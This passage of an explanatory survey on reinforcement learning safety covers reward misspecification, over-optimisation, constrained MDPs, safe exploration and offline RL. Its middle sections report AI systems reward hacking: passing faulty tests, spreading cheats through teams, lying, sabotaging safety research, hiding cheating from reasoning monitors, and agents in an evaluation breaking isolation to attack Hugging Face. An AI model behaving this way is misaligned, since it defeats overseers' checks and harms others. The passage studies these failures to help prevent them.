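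In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied such failures more systematically. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some gave part of the goal too little weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and some measured the right quantity in too small an area. They then made the policies more capable, mainly by using larger networks.

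Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward as capability rose. In four of those cases the drop was abrupt, because the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, the goal was short journeys and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so it never finished its journey. If 19 cars drive at 30 m/s while the twentieth is stopped, the average speed is 28.5 m/s, which is higher than if all 20 drive at 25 m/s so that it can merge.

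Observing smaller policies would not have revealed this problem. The proxy and the true reward were also strongly correlated in most cases, so correlation is weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise. However, Pan and colleagues chose the proxies for their flaws, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

With a learned reward model, the decline can be smooth enough to predict. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its ratings. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

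They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero for identical policies and grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. Let $d$ be its square root. They tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning. The gains in gold score followed two curves:

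$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain has fallen to zero by $d = 5$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$.

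Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Ordinary noise doesn't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the true scores and the proxy's errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. An answer that scores 4 above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 above average in truth, so answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. One possible explanation for the decline is that the proxy's errors grow for unusual answers.

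Gao and colleagues also found that a larger policy did not over-optimise more, which seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. But Gao's team compared only two policy sizes, while Pan's team varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula for these curves also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model.

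Aouad and colleagues asked how much improvement a given number of ratings can support. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the limit on the KL divergence, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards and $f$ the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. In their model, the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2fM)\}}.$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. If $f$ is 1%, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the ceiling from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations. With 10,000 comparisons, a KL limit above about 5.3 can't raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation.

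In the main experiment, with up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2$ of 0.992). Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), so the result is better evidence of sharply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. A 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the raters, and the experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy on the reward.

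### Training language models on flawed rewards

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write code, use tools and answer open-ended questions. The reward usually comes from automated tests or from another model that acts as a judge. Both are proxies, so wrong code can pass a test, and a judge model may reward style over substance.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares "clean" scores with those from a judge with a known bias. When the judge favoured certain words or self-praise, training kept raising the biased score while the clean score fell or levelled off. Biases towards a certain tone and a certain format each led to no hacking on one dataset, probably because the model rarely produced the favoured behaviour, so training had little to reinforce.

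The changes were smaller in story writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a standard method with a judge model raised a repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6, and the trained model inserted stray symbols into its stories. Comparing pairs of answers and gradually introducing criteria reduced the score to 7.5.

Such quirks have also reached released products. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) recounts how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins unusually often. The reward model OpenAI had built for a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on answers from the earlier ones, which spread the habit.

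Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two models on ordinary coding tasks and on tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested them on problems they could pass only by breaking the instructions. The models cheated on 0.5% and 6.4% of these problems after ordinary training, and on 52% and 13% after training that rewarded cheating. But both models lied more often on a separate test after ordinary training.

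How a model is trained also affects how soon cheating becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts cheat. Models that cheated more before training didn't always reach that point sooner. Onset came earlier with more attempts per problem, and also when moving from easy problems to hard ones.

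Deng and colleagues also fitted a simple simulator of this process to a few small runs. It predicted the median onset of cheating for new training plans with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each plan. They used the simulator to find an order of problems that almost doubled the training time before cheating began. The method needs a detector for the cheating, so it can't predict the onset of a kind that nobody has identified.

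The effects can spread beyond the tasks used in training. Rogero reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that learning to reward hack also increased deception and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from complex tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested what OpenAI's o3 does when it has been taught that the grader rewards something different from what the people giving instructions want. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed.

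### How trained agents behave when scoring is flawed

Tests of finished models measure what a model does when the scoring is flawed, but they can't show which part of its training caused that behavior.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents coding problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. The models' weights stayed fixed. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, but 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work.

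Vaid found that the cause was a sentence only the teams had received, which said that the system accepts any code that passes the tests they can see. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted it.

Cheating then spread through a shared record of the team's work. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) who saw the results still cheated. Agents may have taken the record partly as permission to cheat and partly as a demonstration of how to pass.

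In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating on the first problem from 30% to 12% after three rounds. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so agents that cheated on one problem didn't always cheat on another. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates may not apply to other work.

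A more serious case occurred during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined it for METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they should have been isolated, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seemed to do this mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, and less to steal answers.

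Many of these agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks, so they could not pass honestly. They were also wrong about what the scorer checked. Rogero adds that OpenAI had earlier kept training models that were exploiting one of its internal systems, which may have reinforced such behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that period, so their findings don't establish that training caused the attack.

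Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. A report by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that they generally do, except for GPT models. Results on SpecBench, a set of long coding tasks, showed the opposite. The evidence Rogero surveys is clearer that cheating becomes more sophisticated as models improve.

### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$. The learner maximises the proxy reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$. For a single choice, the best policy is

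$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\big(\hat{r}(a)/\lambda\big),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the proxy reward. Suppose the reference policy takes the short corridor on 10% of deliveries, and the proxy wrongly puts that corridor 1.9 ahead. With $\lambda = 1$, the new policy takes it 43% of the time, and with $\lambda = 10$ only 12%. But the penalty would limit the change just as much if the proxy were right.

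In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and it didn't produce a better policy at a given distance from the initial one. They also note that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behaviour without adding much to the KL divergence.

Reward ensembles, like ensembles of transition models, use disagreement as a warning, so they miss any mistake that all the models share. If five reward models score an answer 9, 8, 9, 8 and 2, a cautious learner can use the lowest score instead of the average of 7.2. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of this approach. In the title of one, Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

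Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. Suppose someone chose the −100 for a fall while testing in a building where nobody walks below the stairs. Any penalty for hitting a person would have led to the same behaviour there, so the robot can't infer that penalty from the written reward. In a building where people use the stairs, a cautious planner treats the penalty as unknown and avoids the risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 and tested it in a small grid world. It works only if the robot's state includes the new feature, and it may also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless.

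Another option is to ask people about the uncertainty that matters most. With a fall probability of 2%, the short corridor is the better choice only if the penalty for a fall should be less than 140. The designer therefore only has to judge whether a fall is worse than that, and doesn't need an exact figure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a written proxy reward, and proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the corrected reward does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. People can still give wrong answers about harms they can't see. Rogero mentions a simulated claw that was supposed to pick up a ball but fooled the person watching by just hovering in front of it.

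Designers can also use a separate safety constraint to limit a known harm, or record what the reward omits in a document called a Reward Report. Both methods require someone to notice the harm first.

A better checker, with no faulty tests and none that the agent can alter, makes it harder for a coding agent to cheat. But Deng and colleagues point out that closing every loophole in advance gets harder as training environments become more complex. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour.

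A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch some of the remaining cheating. Using the monitor's verdict as part of the reward is risky, because the model may learn to keep cheating without revealing it in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in 2025.

MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model during training that exploiting the reward was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat on the training tasks, but the bad behaviour spread less to other situations. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that strict warnings against cheating increased misalignment. Inoculation prompting limits the side effects of a flawed reward but does not repair the reward, and Rogero notes that later work found gaps in the protection.

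## Keeping a learner safe while it explores

A learner has to try actions whose effects it doesn't know, and some of those actions may do lasting harm. A penalty in the reward discourages harm but doesn't limit it. With a penalty of 100 for a fall, the robot takes the short corridor whenever the fall probability is below 2.7%, however many falls that adds up to over the years. The main alternative is to set a limit on harm that is separate from the reward.

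### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a second number for each state and action, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a limit $d$. The aim is to find

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward and $J_c$ is the expected total cost. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

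Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and earns no reward, the limit on average cost is 0.02 per delivery, and the real probability of a fall in the short corridor is 5%. The short corridor then earns 9.5 on average and the long one 7. The best policy within the limit takes the short corridor on a random 40% of deliveries. Falls then occur on 2% of all deliveries, exactly the limit, and the average reward is 8. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but here any such policy either breaks the limit or earns only 7.

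Lagrangian methods solve a CMDP by turning the limit into a price. They charge $\lambda$ for each unit of cost, look for a policy that maximises $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$, and adjust the price as they go:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,[J_c(\pi) - d]\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty per fall changes. The penalty rises while the rate of falls is over the limit and drops while the rate is under it. The designer only has to choose an acceptable rate of falls, and the program works out the penalty. In the example, the right penalty is 2.5/0.05 = 50, because the short corridor earns 2.5 more per delivery and causes 0.05 more falls.

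Adjusting the penalty for falls can make training unstable. When the penalty is below 50, the best policy always takes the short corridor, so falls occur on 5% of deliveries and the penalty rises. Once it passes 50, the best policy always takes the long corridor, so there are no falls and the penalty drops again. The fall rate may average 2% over training, but at any moment the policy is either breaking the limit or more cautious than it needs to be.

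### Average cost, probability of harm and any harm at all

A CMDP limits the average cost, which is the weakest of three common limits. If $C$ is the total cost of one episode, they are:

- average cost: $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$;
- probability of harm: $\mathbb{P}(C > 0) \le \delta$;
- any harm at all: $\mathbb{P}(C > 0) = 0$.

The policy that takes the short corridor 40% of the time meets the first limit, with $d = 0.02$, but fails the last. Any policy that ever uses that corridor also fails the last limit, unless the fall probability is exactly zero. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a more general form of this limit, in which the total cost must stay below a threshold with probability 1.

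A limit on average damage can also allow some episodes to go far over it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a small problem in which going left earns 1 and causes 1 unit of damage, while going right stops both. If the average damage may not exceed 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its damage averages exactly 5, but a third of its episodes exceed that, and about 2% exceed 20. A policy that always goes left five times and then right earns the same average reward and never causes more than 5 units of damage.

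*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a suitable limit on average cost can guarantee a limit on the probability of harm, but that the two aren't equivalent. Suppose each step in a danger zone costs 1. One robot enters the zone on 1% of its trips and gets stuck there for 100 steps. Another crosses it in one step on every trip. Both have an average cost of 1 per trip, but the second robot is 100 times as likely to enter the zone.

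A limit on probability must also specify the period it covers. A 2% chance of a fall on each delivery gives an 87% chance of at least one fall in 100 deliveries.

If costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if harm has probability zero, so setting $d = 0$ turns the weakest limit into the strictest. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tests ten existing methods with $d = 0$. In its comparison, a method qualifies for the best safety result only if its reward is positive, since a robot could be perfectly safe by never moving. A method qualifies for the best reward only if its probability of safety is at least 50%, which is a low threshold for a limit meant to allow no harm.

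### Safe at the end or safe throughout

Any of these limits can apply to the finished policy alone or to every policy the learner uses along the way. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the stricter case, in which the limits must hold with probability 1 even during training. But *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that many methods for CMDPs don't ensure safety during learning.

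The standard tests are simulated. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared methods on navigation tasks, where a robot has to avoid hazards or fragile objects, and on running tasks with a speed limit. The cost limit was 25 per episode. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was over the limit, and its reward relative to PPO, a standard method that ignores the constraint.

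| Method | Navigation tasks over the limit (of 20) | Speed tasks over the limit (of 6) | Mean navigation reward (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 20 | 6 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 1 | 0.36 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 2 | 0.64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 11 | 0 | 0.30 |
| CPO | 12 | 0 | 0.67 |

Some of these violations are small, with a cost 5% over the limit, but in others the cost is more than double the limit. On the speed tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost by 98% but also reduced the reward by 45%. The navigation tasks are harder because their layouts are more random.

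Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep every update close to the safety limit without using a penalty weight, but it relies on approximations that sometimes lead to bad updates. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian swung between very unsafe and very cautious policies during training more than CPO did. PID-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty weight with a controller that also responds to the current violation and how fast it is changing. It produced very unsafe policies less often than PPO-Lagrangian, but finished over the limit on more navigation tasks.

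Failures during training can be far more common than these figures suggest. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) reports how many of CPO's first 100 training episodes ended in failure: 8 when controlling blood sugar in a simple simulated patient, 72 in a more detailed one, 22 when balancing a pole on a cart and all 100 when running a chemical reactor. CPO has no model of the system, so it has to observe failures before it can learn to avoid them.

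A guarantee for the finished policy doesn't cover failures during training. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train a policy and then calculate a lower bound on the probability that every state in an episode is safe. On the pole-balancing task, their method gave a strong guarantee for at least 50 steps, while no competing method gave a useful one beyond 20. However, training begins with random actions, which could be dangerous on a real system. With the paper's settings, the lower bound also can't exceed about 83%, even if all 2,000 test cases pass.

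### The argument against safe exploration

There is a simple argument that a learner with no prior knowledge can't guarantee safe exploration. It has three premises:

1. Some action causes harm that nobody can undo.
2. The learner doesn't know beforehand what that action does.
3. The only way to find out is to take it.

Two buildings might differ only in whether the floor of the short corridor is sound or collapses under the robot. Until the robot enters the corridor, it gets the same data in both buildings, so any rule that sends it into the sound corridor also sends it into the other. If it refuses to enter, it never earns the higher reward in the building with the sound floor. Refusing is also safe only if the robot knows that its other options are safe. Without prior knowledge, it doesn't even know whether staying in the loading bay is safe, since it might block a fire exit there.

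*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, in sufficiently difficult environments, exploration eventually destroys or incapacitates any agent that is guaranteed to perform as well as possible in the long run. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. It proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

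The argument is valid, but in practice at least one premise is often false or only partly true.

### Ways out

The designer may know a safe starting policy, such as always taking the long corridor. This weakens the second premise, but it gives the robot no information about the short corridor. Tian and colleagues' method, RL-AR, combines a cautious controller with a learned policy. It relies almost entirely on the controller in unfamiliar states and shifts towards the learned policy as experience accumulates. RL-AR had no failures in the first 100 episodes on any of the four tasks. The controller alone had none either, but it didn't improve with experience. A shield can also restrict a learner to actions that the designer considers safe.

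RL-AR's safety depends on the controller's model of the system. In the simple blood-sugar task, failures began when two of the patient's real parameters were at most 3/8 of the values in the model.

Smooth dynamics weaken the third premise, because the result of one action limits what a similar action can do. Suppose a robot turns 30 cm from the edge of the stairs and skids 10 cm at 1 m/s. If the skid can grow by at most 20 cm for each extra 1 m/s, any speed up to 2 m/s is safe. The robot then tries 1.5 m/s and skids only 12 cm, which shows that speeds up to 2.4 m/s are safe, even though it has never driven that fast. But if the tyres suddenly lose their grip at 1.8 m/s, the smoothness assumption is false and the robot may go over the edge.

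A learner can fail in a simulator without doing real harm, but the simulator's errors can still cause failures later, even if robust planning allows for some of those errors. When Tian and colleagues trained CPO and two other methods in an estimated simulator before running them in the actual environment, failures there became less common but continued in nearly every case.

Advice is another way to learn what an action does without taking it. Plaut and colleagues measure success by the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in every round. A 1% risk in each of 100 rounds leaves a 37% chance of avoiding one throughout. Their algorithm asks a mentor for help, and it needs to ask less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a program could learn when mistakes are harmless. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking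 for Help*, extend this to MDPs with irreversible actions by letting the learner apply advice to similar states. The number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. If it grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the learner would ask 100 questions in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million.

A mentor's advice is useful only if the mentor knows the answer and the learner can tell which states are similar. A robot that has no sensor for water, for example, may apply advice about a dry floor to a wet one.

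Finally, designers can make trials reversible, which removes the first premise. They might lower the robot's speed, pad it or hang a net below the stairs. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* compares this to the way parents protect children while they explore, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck.

### Counting trials

Without one of these escapes, a robot can measure the risk of the short corridor only by driving through it and counting its falls. Ruling out a fall probability above the 2.7% threshold with 95% confidence takes 109 trips without a fall. Even if the true probability is 1%, the robot has only about a one-in-three chance of managing that, so the test is more likely to cause a fall than to show that the corridor is acceptable.

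As a rule of thumb, ruling out a risk above $r$ with 95% confidence takes about $3/r$ trials without harm, so a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million trials. The test is likely to succeed only if the true risk is well below the limit. The chance of success is about 22% if the true risk is half the limit and about 74% if it is a tenth.

A net below the stairs would make this test practical, because each fall would leave the robot with a few scratches instead of destroying it. The count would still apply only to the test conditions, such as a dry floor.

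### Expanding a known safe region

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) turns the idea behind the skidding example into a general method. It defines safety as the ability to recover, so a state is safe under a policy if the system always returns from it to a target, such as a pendulum standing upright. These safe states form the region of attraction.

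To find this region, they use a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. Let $f(x,a)$ be the next state after action $a$ in state $x$. If

$$v\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) < v(x)$$

for every state below a certain height, other than the target itself, the system keeps moving downhill and can't leave the bowl.

The learner doesn't know $f$, so it uses a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every input, and it is more certain near recorded data. The method repeats four steps:

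1. Fit the Gaussian process to the recorded transitions.
2. Find a policy, and the largest region in which it lowers $v$ even in the worst case that the model considers plausible.
3. Inside that region, take the action with the most uncertain result, as long as even the worst plausible result stays inside.
4. Return to the safe policy if the system gets close to the edge, and add the new data.

Each measurement reduces the uncertainty nearby, so the safe region can grow. In a simulation, the learner began with a pendulum model in which the mass was too low and there was no friction. After 50 measurements, it had a much better policy and a larger safe region, and the pendulum never fell.

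The proof requires smooth dynamics, a policy that is safe near the target, and a model with reliable uncertainty estimates. In the experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used narrower uncertainty ranges than the theory requires. They also checked the downhill condition on a grid of states, which becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

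ActSafe is designed for larger problems. It keeps a set $Q$ of models that are consistent with the data and uses different models for reward and safety:

$$\max_\pi \max_{f\in Q} J_r(\pi,f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'\in Q} J_c(\pi,f')\le d.$$

The learner estimates reward under the most favourable model consistent with the data, which encourages exploration, but it must keep the cost within the limit even under the least favourable one. Suppose the data are consistent with any fall probability from 0 to 4% in the short corridor, and the limit is 0.02 falls per delivery. The robot may then take that corridor on at most half of its deliveries. If more data lower the top of the range to 2.5%, it may take the corridor on up to 80% of them.

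Before pursuing the reward, ActSafe runs the safe policies with the most uncertain results for a fixed number of episodes. A learner that only pursues the reward might never collect the data it needs to expand its set of safe policies. For example, it may have to test its brakes on a ramp that gives no reward before it can safely use a faster route.

A theorem by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, every policy used during learning meets the limit. The learner also ends up with nearly the best policy it can reach through a series of safe steps. The theorem assumes smooth dynamics, a reliable model and at least one policy known to be safe at the start. Because the limit applies to average cost, the robot in the example can fall once in every 50 deliveries and still count as safe.

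ActSafe with Gaussian processes learned to control a simulated pendulum without any violations, but its final reward was lower than that of less cautious methods. The team also tested a neural-network version that learns from camera images, using tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. This version broke the limits much less than CPO, LAMBDA and one other method, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

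All the methods in that comparison had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations didn't count. This was less than 5% of the data, but for a robot that takes ten actions a second, it would be more than five hours of possibly unsafe driving. As and colleagues suggest that a team could run the warm-up under supervision.

### Checking safety on sampled models

It is usually impractical to find the worst model in a large set. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a limited number of models, $f_1,\dots,f_M$, and require the policy to be safe in each of them:

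$$J_c(\pi,f_m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M.$$

With enough samples, at least one sampled model is very likely to be close to the real system, and the margin $\Delta$ covers the remaining difference. As with ActSafe, the proof requires a safe initial policy and a known bound on the initial model's error.

Exploration is also a constraint here, so each policy has to visit states whose uncertainties add up to at least a set amount. If the highest-reward policy already does this, the robot doesn't explore any further. If no safe policy can, the remaining uncertainty is small enough to stop exploring.

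Vignola and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. They limited the energy lost in collisions to a level that allowed light contact. They first trained the model on 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, from a safe but mediocre policy. Over 75 episodes on the real car, repeated three times, the method improved the reward and stayed within the limit. A version that used the average estimate of collision energy instead of checking every model lost more energy in collisions.

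The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, which used five neural networks instead of samples from a Gaussian process. The proof can also require a very large number of samples. The method limits only the average cost, so a single episode could still end in a serious crash. Someone has to put the car back at the start after each episode, which is easy after a light collision with tyres but impossible after irreversible harm.

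## Learning and testing a policy from recorded data

Offline, or batch, reinforcement learning uses only recorded data, so the program can't hurt anyone while it learns. Hospitals, for example, have records of many thousands of treatments, and no hospital would let a program experiment freely on patients to collect more. The aim is to improve on the recorded decisions because, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out, they may have been poor.

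The drawback is that an offline learner can't test its own conclusions. Suppose a delivery log contains 990 trips through the long corridor and 10 through the short one, with no falls. If the real fall probability in the short corridor is 5%, all ten trips will still be safe 60% of the time. From this log, the counting estimator gives the short corridor a value of 10, although its true value is 4.5. An offline learner keeps that estimate until someone deploys the policy, whereas a robot that learned by acting would start using the short corridor, and its falls would soon correct the estimate.

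The error also spreads to other states. Q-learning values each state by its best next action, so it would value the loading bay before the fork at 0.9 × 10 = 9 instead of 6.3. As in model exploitation, taking the maximum favours inflated estimates, which here usually belong to the actions with the fewest records. Neural networks don't solve this, because they too are unlikely to perform well where data are sparse, as *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes.

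### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the data include the states and actions that a policy would visit. Let $\mu$ be the logging policy, which produced the data, and let $d_\mu(s,a)$ be the share of its time that it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a new policy $\pi$, one common measure is

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_\mu(s,a)}.$$

A value near 1 means good coverage. In the delivery log, $C_\pi$ is about 1.01 for a policy that always takes the long corridor and 100 for one that always takes the short corridor. If the new policy uses an action that the logging policy never takes, $C_\pi$ is infinite, and more data from the same source won't help.

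A policy can also reach states that are missing from the data even when each of its actions is common there. Suppose doctors often give a high dose of some drug, but never more than three times in a row. If a policy gives the high dose every time, the fourth dose puts the patient in a state that no record contains.

### Pessimism

The standard remedy is pessimism, which means judging a policy by a low estimate of its value. Exploration uses the opposite approach, optimism, which works only if the learner can try an uncertain action and observe the result.

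The guarantee takes only one line to prove. Let $\hat{V}(\pi)$ be the estimated value of a policy and $b(\pi)$ a margin of error. Assume that, with high probability, every policy's true value is within its margin. The learner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\hat V - b$. Then, for any other policy $\pi$,

$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\pi) - b(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi) - b(\pi) \;\ge\; V(\pi) - 2b(\pi).$$

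The first and last steps use the margins, and the middle one holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised estimate. The learner therefore loses at most $2b(\pi)$ compared with any policy $\pi$. If the data cover one good policy well, the learned policy will be nearly as good, even if the data cover the others poorly. Without the penalty, the loss also depends on the margin of whichever policy the learner picks, which may be the one with the worst coverage.

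Suppose the margin for the short corridor after $n$ trips is $110/\sqrt{n}$, the same size as the earlier exploration bonus. With ten safe trips, its penalised value is 10 − 34.8 = −24.8, so the robot stays in the long corridor. The robot would switch only after 1,345 safe trips through the short corridor. If the short corridor is perfectly safe, the robot gives up 3 per delivery until then.

The best-known algorithms apply this idea in different ways:

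- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only actions similar to those in the data.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions in general and raises those of actions in the data.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never estimates the value of an action outside the data. It learns from the better recorded actions in each state.
- Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) copies the baseline policy wherever a state and action have too few records.
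- Model-based methods often subtract a penalty from the reward where the models in an ensemble disagree.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced IQL in 2021 and compared it with other methods on six maze datasets. A simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal, often by combining parts of different recorded routes. Plain imitation succeeded in about 17% of attempts, CQL in 51% and IQL in 63%. However, NEUBAY's results with long model rollouts show that explicit pessimism isn't always necessary.

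Knowing a problem's structure can greatly reduce the data needed. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied problems in which each state variable depends on only a few others. Algorithms that used this structure found better policies than algorithms that ignored it, and did so with orders of magnitude less data. Simão also proved that safe policy improvement is possible when the learner has to estimate the logging policy from the data.

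Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, argue that CQL restricts only actions, so a policy can still drift into unrecorded states, as in the example of repeated high doses. Their method trains a classifier to recognise combinations of state and action outside the data. It then limits how often a policy may visit these combinations in a learned model, and separately limits medical harms. They prove that the resulting policy is likely to stay within the data for a fixed number of steps, but their experiments use simpler substitutes for the type of classifier used in the proof.

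### Off-policy evaluation by reweighting

Before anyone uses a new policy, they need an estimate of how well it will perform. Off-policy evaluation produces this estimate from data gathered by another policy. The classic method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the policy that gathered them.

The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, each action and each next state. When we divide its probability under the new policy $\pi$ by its probability under the logging policy $\mu$, the starting state and the transition probabilities cancel out. For a record with $H$ steps, this leaves

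$$\rho = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The estimate is the average of $\rho_i G_i$ over all records, where $G_i$ is the return of record $i$. It needs no transition model, and it is correct on average if the logging policy has some chance of taking each action that the new policy would take.

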